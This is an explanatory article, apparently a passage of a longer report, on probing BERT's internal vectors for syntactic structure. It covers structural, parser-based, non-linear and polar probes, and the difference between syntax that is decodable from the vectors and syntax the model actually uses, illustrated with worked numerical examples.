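# Probing BERT for syntax, and testing whether BERT uses what the probes find

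## BERT, parse trees and probes

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. They trained it mostly to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, using text without grammatical labels. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. To find out whether BERT had learned to form anything like these trees, researchers trained small additional models, called probes, to predict grammatical properties from the vectors of numbers that BERT computes for each word. The probes did well, but their success doesn't by itself show that BERT depends on the same information when it predicts a word. Much of the dispute over probing is about when researchers can infer the second from the first.

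### How BERT represents a sentence

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word is one token, while a rare word is split into several. For each token, the network adds up three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to. The sum then goes through 12 layers in the smaller version (BERT-base) or 24 in the larger (BERT-large). Each layer produces a new vector for every token, with 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

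Within a layer, the new vector for a token mixes in information from the tokens on both sides, through a weighting mechanism called attention. The vector for "keys" therefore differs between a sentence about a locksmith and one about a piano. A *representation* here means the vector that a model computes for a word in its sentence at a given layer. In BERT-base, a sentence of seven one-token words has 84 representations, 12 for each word, so any study of "BERT's representation" of a word has to specify the layer.

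BERT's main training task is to restore missing words. The training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with a mask symbol at 80% of these positions and with a random token at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the remaining 10%. The network uses the last layer's vector at each picked position to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make the original token more probable. The word has to be hidden because information flows in both directions, so a visible word could reach its own prediction through its neighbours. The program uses some random and unchanged tokens because the mask symbol does not occur in the text people later apply the model to. In a second task, the network predicts whether one passage followed another in the source, which is true of half the pairs. The training text consisted of about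 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

There is some reason to expect grammar to emerge from this. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". Someone who read only the last six words would think the store was out of food. A reader who parses the whole sentence knows that the chef was, and so expects the text to continue with the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant more than with the chef trying the next store. A model that tracked which noun goes with "was" would predict the following text better, though this doesn't show whether a given network has learned any syntax.

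### Constituents and dependencies

Take the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes". One way to write down its structure is to bracket the groups of words that act as units, which linguists call constituents:

]] [goes]]

Here "the keys" is a noun phrase, "holds the keys" is a verb phrase that contains it, and "The boy that holds the keys" is a larger noun phrase that is the subject of the sentence.

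A dependency tree leaves out the phrases and links each word directly to the word that governs it, except for the root, which has no governor. In "The boy that holds the keys goes", the root is "goes", which governs its subject, "boy". "Boy" governs "The" and "holds", the verb of the clause that describes the boy. "Holds" governs "that" and "keys", and "keys" governs the second "the". The seven words are therefore connected by six links. Each link can also carry a label for the grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

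The distance between two words in this tree, counted in links, can differ greatly from their distance in the sentence. "Keys" is right next to "goes", but the path between them runs through "holds" and "boy" and is three links long. "Boy" is four words further back than "keys" but only one link from "goes". The distances between all pairs of words also determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because any two words at distance 1 must be joined by a link. Hewitt and Manning built their structural probe on this fact.

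### What a probe is, and where the method came from

To probe BERT for a property such as grammatical number, a researcher takes sentences in which each noun is labeled singular or plural. BERT processes the sentences with its weights frozen, and the researcher stores each noun's vector from one layer. A small model, called a probe, then learns to predict the label from the vector alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers, adds a constant, and uses the logistic function to turn the result into a probability of "singular". Training changes only the probe's 768 weights and the constant. The result of the experiment is the probe's accuracy on sentences kept out of training.

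A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. If 68% of the nouns in a corpus are singular, a rule that always answers "singular" is right 68% of the time, and a probe with 70% accuracy is barely better. In this report, a property is *decodable* if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the representations better than a baseline can.

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to 2015 work on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system to see what syntax it had learned, since it lacked the explicit syntactic components of older systems.

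In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers on vectors that each represented a whole sentence. The classifiers had to recover the sentence's length, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two words came first. When the vector was just the average of the sentence's word vectors, a classifier could predict the length, sorted into eight bins, with 45% to 65% accuracy, against 20% for always naming the most common bin. The average contained this information as an unintended by-product. The values in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them gives a result closer to zero, and the classifier could use the vector's magnitude to predict sentence length.

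Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended the approach to ten "probing tasks". Several concerned grammar: the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of constituents at the top of it, the tense of the main verb, and the number of the subject. Averaged word vectors again did surprisingly well on some tasks, including subject number. This was partly because in 75.9% of the test sentences most of the nouns had the same number as the subject, so a classifier could often give the right answer without information about which noun was the subject.

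Other researchers wanted to use probes to learn how a network arrives at its output. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks to work out bracketed sums one symbol at a time. There are at least two ways to work out (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). Someone who solves the innermost bracket first has −1 after reading the 3, while someone who keeps a running total has 6. Hupkes and her co-authors trained linear probes to predict both sequences of intermediate values from the network's internal state. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. They kept the probe linear so that it would read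 out a value instead of computing one, and warned that a more complex classifier might infer features that the network does not use.

The closest forerunner of the work on BERT is *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018). They studied models that combine a left-to-right language model with a right-to-left one, built with three different kinds of network. To recover constituent trees, they used a linear classifier to label every stretch of words independently, then resolved any overlaps. This method reached an F1 score near 80 on the best layer of each model, compared with 18.1 on static word vectors. (F1 combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of true constituents found, on a scale to 100.) Part of speech was easiest to read from low layers, constituents from the same layers or higher ones, and links between pronouns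 and their antecedents from layers higher still.

BERT appeared two months later. Each of its layers combines left and right context, and it set new records on eleven language tasks, but those scores don't show which properties of a sentence its vectors encode. In *What Do You Learn from Context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues therefore asked what vectors like BERT's encode that static word vectors do not, and devised edge probing to compare models across many kinds of grammatical and semantic label. Hewitt and Manning tried to recover the whole dependency tree from the vectors.

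### Agreement as a test of behaviour

Subject-verb agreement can also be used to test BERT for syntax, without a probe. In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the boy goes" and "the boys go". In "The boy that holds the keys goes", the noun nearest the verb is plural, so making the verb agree with the most recent noun would wrongly give "go". A noun like "keys", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an *attractor*.

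Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made this a standard test for neural networks with their 2016 paper, *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They drew about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases. This low rate overstates the network's ability, because most agreement in real text is easy. A version that received only the sentence's common nouns, in order, erred in just 4.2%. Where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network erred in 6.5% of sentences with singular subjects and 5.4% of those with plural ones, while the nouns-only version erred in 46.4% overall. With four attractors in a row, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%.

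The same kind of network did worse than chance on the harder cases when it was trained only to predict the next word. Linzen and his co-authors concluded that word prediction alone does not provide enough signal to learn such dependencies. A 2018 study soon contradicted this. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that Gulordava and colleagues found high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian with LSTMs trained only to predict the next word.

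The test takes a slightly different form for BERT, because BERT fills gaps. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) replace "goes" with the mask symbol in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and check whether BERT gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT does well on this *agreement task*, so information about grammatical number must reach its predictions somehow.

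### Decodable and used

Lasri and colleagues divide this research into three kinds. In *diagnostic* studies, researchers train probes on frozen representations. In *behavioural* studies, such as those using the agreement task, they test what the model can do by looking only at its predictions on chosen sentences. In *causal* studies, they alter something inside the model while it is running, for example by erasing a property from one layer's vectors, and measure how the predictions change. Lasri and colleagues propose a method that combines all three, which they call "usage-based" probing. The researcher picks a task that no model can solve without the property, uses a probe to find an encoding of the property, removes that encoding, and checks whether performance on the task falls. The name is unrelated to usage-based theories of grammar, which concern how people acquire language.

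A toy model with two numbers per word shows why the combination is needed. Suppose it represents the subject as a vector (a, b), with a = b = +1 for singular subjects and a = b = −1 for plural ones. The output layer does not use b and gives the singular verb form the probability σ(2a), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. This probability is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 for a singular subject and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 for a plural one, so the model always gives the correct form the higher probability.

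A probe trained on b alone is 100% accurate. Setting b to 0 for every word changes no predictions, because the output is still σ(2a). Setting a to 0 makes the output σ(0) = 0.5 for every subject, which is chance. The table also shows a third intervention, reversing the sign of a, and the accuracy of a new probe trained on both coordinates after each change.

| Change to the vector | New probe on a and b | Model's choice of verb form |
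|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | always correct |
| b set to 0 | 100%, from a | always correct |
| a set to 0 | 100%, from b | chance |
| sign of a reversed | 100% | always wrong |

The probe column is the same in every row, while the model's behaviour ranges from always right to always wrong. Inspecting the probe's weights wouldn't help either, because a logistic probe trained from zero on the original vectors divides its weight equally between a and b, which are identical in its training data.

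In the terms used from here on, number is decodable from both coordinates, but the model *uses* only the encoding in a, because changing a changes the predictions in the way that number implies and changing b does not. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding like a *functional* and one like b *spurious*. "Spurious" here means only that b plays no part in the prediction, since b tracks number perfectly. An encoding like b can easily arise without anyone having put it there, as the averaged word vectors of Adi and colleagues show.

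So a high probe score does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. But any information the model does use must be present in its representations, because the later layers compute everything from those vectors. If the vectors were identical for singular and plural subjects, the predictions would be identical too. Lasri and colleagues therefore treat extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use.

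A weak probe can miss information that BERT uses. Suppose a layer encoded grammatical number as the product of two coordinates, each +1 or −1, with singular where the signs match and plural where they differ. A linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, but a network with further non-linear layers could compute the product and always choose the right verb form. A linear probe's failure therefore rules out only a linear encoding at that layer. BERT has non-linear steps in every layer, so later layers could still use a non-linear encoding.

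## Hewitt and Manning's structural probe

Most earlier probes predicted one label at a time, such as the number of a noun. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the vectors of BERT and similar models contain the whole dependency tree of a sentence. They looked for one linear map that, in every sentence, puts words close together if they are close in the tree and far apart if they are not.

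### From vectors to a tree

In "The dog chased cats", the root "chased" governs "dog" and "cats", and "dog" governs "The". The path from "The" to "cats" has three links, so their tree distance is 3.

The probe uses one vector for each word, taken from a chosen layer of BERT. If BERT has split a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average the tokens' vectors. The probe multiplies each vector h by a matrix B with k rows. The product Bh is a list of k numbers, which can be pictured as the word's position in a k-dimensional space. Training changes B but not BERT. If k is 768, the length of BERT-base's vectors, B has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, so a linear probe is not necessarily small.

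The probe needs B because a word's vector has to encode more than the word's place in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that raw vector distances equal to the tree distances would be convincing evidence of an embedded tree, but that other information, such as meaning, also affects the raw distances. B lets the probe ignore the parts of the vector that have nothing to do with the tree.

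Suppose B has three rows and places "chased" at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 0, 1). The probe's prediction for a pair of words is the squared distance between their points, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². This is the sum of the squared differences in the three coordinates.

| Pair | Difference between the points | Squared distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
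| dog, chased | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chased, cats | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| The, chased | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| dog, cats | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| The, cats | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

This placement is perfect. A real probe makes errors, and training tries to reduce them. For a set of sentences with known trees, it minimises

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over i, j of |d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d is the tree distance. A sentence has n² pairs if every pair counts in both orders and each word also counts as a pair with itself. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating the sum.

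Suppose a partly trained probe places "cats" at (0.8, 0, 1) and the other words correctly. The squared distance from "cats" is 1.64 to "chased", 1.04 to "dog" and 2.04 to "The", while the tree distances are 1, 2 and 3. The errors are 0.64, 0.96 and 0.96. Each pair is counted in both orders, so the errors add up to 5.12, and the sentence contributes 5.12/16 = 0.32 to the total.

Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words without a loop and has the smallest total distance. They can't just join the words at distance 1, because a trained probe almost never predicts exactly 1. One way to find the minimum spanning tree is to go through the pairs of words from nearest to farthest, joining each pair unless a path already connects them. With "cats" misplaced, this joins "The" to "dog" (1), "dog" to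 "chased" (1) and "dog" to "cats" (1.04), which connects every word.

So the predicted tree links "cats" directly to "dog". Its *undirected unlabelled attachment score* (UUAS) is the share of the true tree's links that it contains, ignoring direction and label. It contains two of the three links, so its UUAS is 67%.

Distances don't show which of two linked words governs the other, so Hewitt and Manning train a second matrix to predict each word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. Under this matrix, the squared length of a word's vector, ‖Bh‖², should equal its depth. In the perfect placement above, the squared lengths match the depths: 0 for "chased", 1 for "dog" and "cats", and 2 for "The". The shallower of two linked words is the governor, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root. In this example one set of points gives both distances and depths,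 but Hewitt and Manning fit the two matrices separately.

### Why squared distances fit trees

Hewitt and Manning chose squared distance because it worked better than plain distance, and left the reason for future work. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, found a mathematical reason. In the perfect placement, every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to every other link. The path from "The" to "cats" takes three steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the straight-line distance between its ends is √3, and the squared distance is 3, the number of links.

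The same construction works for any tree. The root sits at the origin, and every other word sits one unit away from its governor, along an axis that no other link uses. The squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions.

Plain distance can't do this for most trees. It works for "The dog chased cats" because that tree is a chain, so the four words can sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. But it fails for "The dog chased cats yesterday", where "chased" also governs "yesterday". "Dog" and "cats" are each at distance 1 from "chased" and at distance 2 from each other, so "chased" must be the midpoint of a straight line between them. The same is true of "dog" and "yesterday", so "yesterday" would have to be at the same point as "cats", even though the two words are two links apart. With squared distance, "yesterday" can be placed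 along a fourth dimension. Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any power of the distance below 2, some tree doesn't fit.

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network could approximate this geometry by placing each word at distance 1 from its governor in a random direction. Training could therefore plausibly produce such an encoding, but this isn't evidence that BERT's layers build one this way.

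BERT's vectors fit the ideal only roughly. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to BERT-large and measured the average squared length of each kind of link, which would be 1 if the fit were exact. The averages ranged from about 1.2 (for instance, between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause) to about 2.5 (between a passive verb and its auxiliary). Prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. The researchers suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

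Work on later models also finds that the deviations are systematic. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored the structural probe separately on each grammatical relation. Most of the variation could be predicted from how far apart the related words tend to be in the sentence, how much that distance varies, and how diverse the governing words are. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compares English sentences in which the subject and verb of an embedded clause are always the same number of links apart in the dependency tree. Relative to a baseline sentence, the probe's distance between the two words was smaller in finite clauses and larger in infinitival ones, at a majority of layers in all 13 models. The paper attributes this to a unit of structure from another grammatical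 theory that dependency trees don't represent. If that's right, a probe trained only on dependency trees can also pick up other structure.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed sentences. They used the Stanford Dependencies scheme to define which words are linked. They probed both BERT and ELMo, an earlier model that combines two LSTM language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left.

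Hewitt and Manning needed baselines because a minimum spanning tree always has the right number of links, and some will be correct by luck. The simplest baseline links each word to the next, without a probe. The other three apply the probe to vectors that should help a parser but don't come from a trained contextual network. One uses ELMo's vectors for isolated words, which are the same in every sentence. Another replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over the whole sentence, halving a word's weight with each step of distance. The last feeds the isolated-word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights that is as large as ELMo's.

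The table gives UUAS and three other measures. The distance correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and true distances, which is 1 when their orders agree completely. The depth correlation is the same measure for depths. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the depth probe finds the root. UUAS and root accuracy leave out punctuation.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root accuracy | Depth correlation |
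|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, isolated words | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

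The left-to-right chain gets nearly half of the links right, because many English words are next to their governor or dependent. The most informative comparison is the random recurrent layer, an untrained network of ELMo's size that mixes context into its vectors. It scores 59.8. Hewitt and Manning found that this baseline's trees mostly differ from the left-to-right chain in simple ways. BERT-large scores 22.7 points higher than the random layer, so the probe detects something that training put into the vectors.

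The isolated-word vectors do worse than the chain on UUAS because they contain no information about position. Yet they identify the root in 54.3% of sentences, probably because the root is usually a verb and an isolated word's vector is often enough to recognise one. The baseline for root accuracy is therefore high, and BERT-large's 90.1% should be compared with the random layer's 64.4%.

Hewitt and Manning's abstract describes the findings as evidence that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the vectors. A UUAS of 82.5 means the probe misses more than one link in six. If the errors were independent, it would recover every link in a 20-link sentence only about 2% of the time (0.825²⁰ ≈ 0.02). Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the real share should be higher. Still, "entire" is a better description of what the probe tries to predict, the distances between all pairs of words,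 than of what it recovers.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in B, and so the number of dimensions the probe can use. Adding rows beyond 64 or 128 gave no improvement, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. ELMo and both sizes of BERT needed about the same number of rows, which Hewitt and Manning noted "with curiosity" but did not explain. Geometry may be part of the explanation. The distance correlation covers sentences of 5 to 50 words, and embedding a 50-word tree exactly takes 49 dimensions, so 64 isn't much more than the longest of these sentences would need. This doesn't explain why the same 64 to 128 dimensions should work for all sentences.

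### What Hewitt and Manning claimed

Hewitt and Manning conclude that for trained models, unlike the baselines, there is a linear map under which squared distances approximate tree distances, and another under which squared lengths approximate depths. They also describe the probe as finding the part of the space "used to encode syntax". Here "used" refers to where the model stores syntactic information. The experiments did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on that information.

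Hewitt acknowledges a related limit in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. Researchers want to know whether a model has learned some phenomenon, but a probe lets them answer only a "proxy question", which is whether the model encodes the phenomenon in a form that the particular probe can extract.

The paper does suggest how tree distances could explain behaviour. A verb is one link from its subject and further from any attractor, so a model with access to these distances could make the verb agree with the nearest noun in the tree. Hewitt's post illustrates this with four sentences that have more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large keeps subject and verb close in all four, although the trees contain errors that no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb. Hewitt warns that this isn't the same as the agreement task, because the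 sentences give BERT the correct verb form. He left a proper study to others.

The reviewers asked why the probe shouldn't predict which word governs each word, as an ordinary dependency parser does. Hewitt and Manning agreed that other probes were possible and that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately, but said parsing accuracy wasn't their aim. They were testing a narrower hypothesis than "BERT has syntactic knowledge", namely that the distance between every pair of words is a global property of the vector space. A probe that only identifies governors could succeed even if this hypothesis were false.

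They give a second reason for predicting distances. Grammarians disagree about which word governs which in some constructions, for example whether a preposition governs its noun. Predicting governors requires choosing one analysis. A probe trained on distances allows the vectors to differ from the annotation on such points while still encoding roughly the same overall structure.

### A parser with the same matrix

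Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) investigated the reviewers' question experimentally in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. The usual argument for a special probe is that probes should be simple. They argued that simplicity concerns the number of parameters, which gives no reason to train a probe differently from a parser. So they kept Hewitt and Manning's matrix and distance function, but replaced the loss with that of the structured perceptron, a standard parsing method.

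The new loss is the total length of the true tree minus the total length of the minimum spanning tree, both measured with the current distances. In the example where "cats" is at (0.8, 0, 1), the squared distances along the true tree's links add up to 1 + 1 + 1.64 = 3.64, and those along the minimum spanning tree's links add up to 1 + 1 + 1.04 = 3.04, so the loss is 0.60. Once the true tree is the shortest one, the loss is zero, whereas Hewitt and Manning's loss still penalises every distance that isn't exactly right, including those between words that aren't linked.

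Hall Maudslay et al. made the comparison in nine languages. They used the last layer of multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and trees from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme designed to be the same across languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the languages, and led by 11.1 points in English. These scores aren't comparable with the 82.5 above, because the model, layer and treebank all differ from those of 2019.

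The structural probe, however, scored higher than the parser on the distance correlation in all nine languages. The researchers then recomputed the correlation using distances along each method's minimum spanning tree, so that a method was no longer penalised for not having trained on distances between unlinked words. After this change, the parser led by an average of 0.0006.

The two measures can differ even on a short sentence. Suppose a parser predicts a distance of 1 for each of the three links in "The dog chased cats", and 2 for every other pair. Its minimum spanning tree is correct, so its UUAS is 100%. But it gives "chased" and "cats" the same distance from "The", even though "cats" is further away. The rank correlation for "The" is therefore 0.87 instead of 1, and the average over the four words is 0.93. In longer sentences, many more pairs would be tied.

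Each method did better on the measure closest to its training objective, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues themselves say is unsurprising. They tentatively recommend UUAS, which the parsing literature has long used and understood, and think anyone proposing a new measure should justify it. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) reply in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* that UUAS alone is not sufficient, since a probe could get a perfect score by separating linked words from unlinked ones, without recovering any longer distance.

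The distance correlation is the more direct test of the claim that BERT's vector space encodes the distances between all words, and the parser's success doesn't refute that claim. UUAS is the better measure of how much of the tree a linear map can recover. The parser scores 11 points higher on UUAS using the same layer of the same model and the same kind of matrix, so the structural probe's UUAS is only a lower bound on what is linearly recoverable. A figure like "BERT encodes 80% of the tree" therefore reflects how the probe was trained as much as it reflects BERT.

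A reviewer objected that the parser has the tree constraint built into its loss, so it can't show that the vectors already contained trees. Hall Maudslay and colleagues thought this reasonable, but answered that it also applies to the structural probe, which trains on the same trees expressed as distances. Neither probe discovers grammar without supervision, so showing that the information comes from BERT requires comparisons such as the one with the random recurrent layer.

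### Other languages

Chi and his co-authors applied the structural probe to multilingual BERT in eleven languages. It did best on layer 7 or 8 of the twelve, and again more than about 64 to 128 dimensions gave no benefit. The average UUAS was 76.8, ranging from 66.3 in Chinese to 83.7 in Czech. The two baselines were a left-to-right chain and a copy of the model whose contextual layers had random weights. On average, the probe scored 22 points above the better baseline for each language, so the 2019 result is not limited to English or to one treebank.

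They then tested each language with a probe trained only on the other ten. The average UUAS fell to 70.4, which is still 15.5 points above the baseline. Transfer was weakest for Chinese, at 51.3. Much of the model's encoding of syntax therefore appears to be common to all the languages. If the model encoded syntax separately for each language, a map learned from the others would have been useless. Chi and colleagues could not determine how much of the transfer is due to words and word parts that the languages share, though they found some transfer between languages that share very few.

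One experiment tested whether the probe depends on the word order it saw in training. French adjectives can come before or after the noun, while those in the German data always come before it. A probe trained on German recovered 93% of the links between French nouns and the adjectives before them, and 90% of the links to the adjectives after them. For a probe trained on Arabic, where adjectives nearly always follow the noun, the figures were 83% and 87%. The probe must therefore represent something about the relation between adjective and noun besides their order.

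Chi and colleagues also looked at the grammatical labels of links, such as "subject" or "object", which the probe had not been trained to predict. For each link they computed B(h_governor − h_dependent), the arrow from dependent to governor after the linear map. The structural probe trains on the lengths of such arrows, yet when the researchers plotted 100,000 of them in two dimensions, arrows with the same label largely formed clusters that combined examples from different languages. The clusters did not follow Universal Dependencies exactly. For instance, adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it formed separate clusters, as did definite and indefinite articles.

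The probe never sees these labels, so it can't have memorised them. In that respect, this evidence is stronger than a high score on labels that a probe did see, but it is weaker in that it relies on looking at plots. The clusters appeared with t-SNE, a plotting method known to be hard to interpret, while a plot of the same arrows with principal component analysis showed no clear trends. The researchers also warn that the map might miss the aspects of the vectors that influence the model's behaviour, and that their methods can't support causal claims.

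### A non-linear version

All of these probes use a linear map. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why BERT should encode trees in a form that suits one. Replacing B with a neural network would add many parameters and make the comparison unfair, so they changed the distance function and left the size of B alone. In their most successful version, a squared distance s becomes

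2 − 2·e^(−s/(2σ²))

where σ is a constant. This formula comes from the radial basis function, or RBF, which machine-learning researchers often use to measure similarity. The new distance grows almost in proportion to s when s is small, and levels off at 2 when s is large.

White and her co-authors tested the RBF probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages. UUAS rose in all six, with gains ranging from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. In English it rose from 58.0 to 62.8. The distance correlation rose in three languages and fell in three. Two other non-linear functions brought no consistent gain. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They also noticed that the RBF formula resembles the one BERT's attention mechanism uses to calculate how much one word draws on another, and speculated that this resemblance explains why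 the RBF probe works well.

The formula gives a reason to doubt the conclusion about non-linearity. With σ = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.55. The order is always preserved, because the new distance increases whenever the old one does. Since a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, an ordinary linear probe with the same matrix B would produce the same tree. The higher UUAS shows that training with the RBF distance and the regularisation that White and colleagues added leads to a better B, but it doesn't show that a linear map cannot recover the tree.

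A more modest explanation in their paper fits the scores. Tree distances are often far above 2, but the RBF distance can't exceed 2, and it becomes less sensitive to changes as words get further apart. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are close together, which determine the tree. This would improve UUAS but do little for the distance correlation. Hall Maudslay's parser also improved UUAS because its training no longer penalised errors in long distances.

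UUAS also depends on the layer and the setup. In English, White and colleagues' linear probe reached 58.0 on the last layer of multilingual BERT, while Chi and colleagues reported 80.1 with the same model and found that layers 7 and 8 did best. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the 22-point gap is far larger than the 4.8 points that the RBF distance added in English.

### Relation types as directions

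The structural probe finds which words are linked, but not the labels of the links. Its distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in each sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction of the arrow between two linked words encodes the missing information. They called their method the polar probe, after polar coordinates, which describe a point by a distance and an angle.

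The polar probe is also a single matrix, but training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is Hewitt and Manning's loss for distances. The second compares pairs of links using the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This loss pushes the cosine towards 1 if the two links have the same label and towards 0 if their labels differ. To label a new link, the researchers compare its arrow with the average arrow for each relation type and choose the closest. An arrow that points the opposite way has the same label, but with governor and dependent swapped.

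In "The dog chased cats", the arrow from "dog" to "chased" is (−1, 0, 0) and the arrow from "cats" to "chased" is (0, 0, −1). Under the polar hypothesis, the arrow from a subject to its verb points in the first direction in every sentence, and the arrow from an object to its verb points in the second. So in "Cats chased the dog", "cats" would be at (1, 0, 0), where "dog" was before.

For some sentences, no set of points can satisfy both losses perfectly. In "big black dog", both adjectives have the same relation to the noun, so their arrows should point in the same direction. If both arrows also have length 1, "big" and "black" end up on the same point, at distance 0, although they are two links apart in the tree. Coenen and colleagues' exact construction avoids this by giving every link its own direction. The polar probe has to compromise, and only experiments can show how well it does in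 practice.

The experiments used web text with Universal Dependencies trees and three models: BERT-large and the newer Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both predict each word from the words before it. To test the directions, the researchers measured how often two links with the same label had more similar arrows than two links with different labels. Chance would give 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw vectors without a probe 80%. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%.

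The raw vectors probably do so well because words of the same part of speech have similar vectors, and part of speech already narrows down the relation. Chi and colleagues did see clusters, but the structural probe does worse than the raw vectors, so training on distances alone doesn't sort the relation types particularly well.

A stricter measure, the labelled attachment score, counts a link only if its two words, direction and label are all correct. In these tests, all on English text, BERT-large reached 70.2%, Llama 62.9% and Mistral 60.6%, all at layer 16. BERT's lead over two much larger models may be due to its access to the context on both sides of a word. Llama computes its vector for "dog" in "The dog chased cats" without using "chased". Adding labels and directions did not change UUAS, and about 128 dimensions were again enough.

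The polar probe's extra accuracy thus comes from supervised labels, and like the structural probe it tests only whether a form of encoding is present. A 2026 study, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applies the method to meaning rather than grammar. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both probes on controlled sentences and found that the probes tend to link nearby words, even where the grammar requires a longer link.

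## Tenney and colleagues' edge probing and the order of BERT's layers

The structural probe has to predict which words of a sentence belong together. In edge probing, the researcher supplies that information, and the probe only labels the kind of unit or relation. This task is easier, but its format suits almost any linguistic annotation. Tenney and colleagues used edge probing to compare how well BERT's vectors encode grammar and meaning, and three of them later used it to study which layers encode each.

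### One format for many tasks

An edge probe predicts a label for one or two given spans (stretches of consecutive words). In "Mary pushed John", the spans might be "Mary" and "pushed", and the label "subject". The probe has access only to the vectors of the words inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

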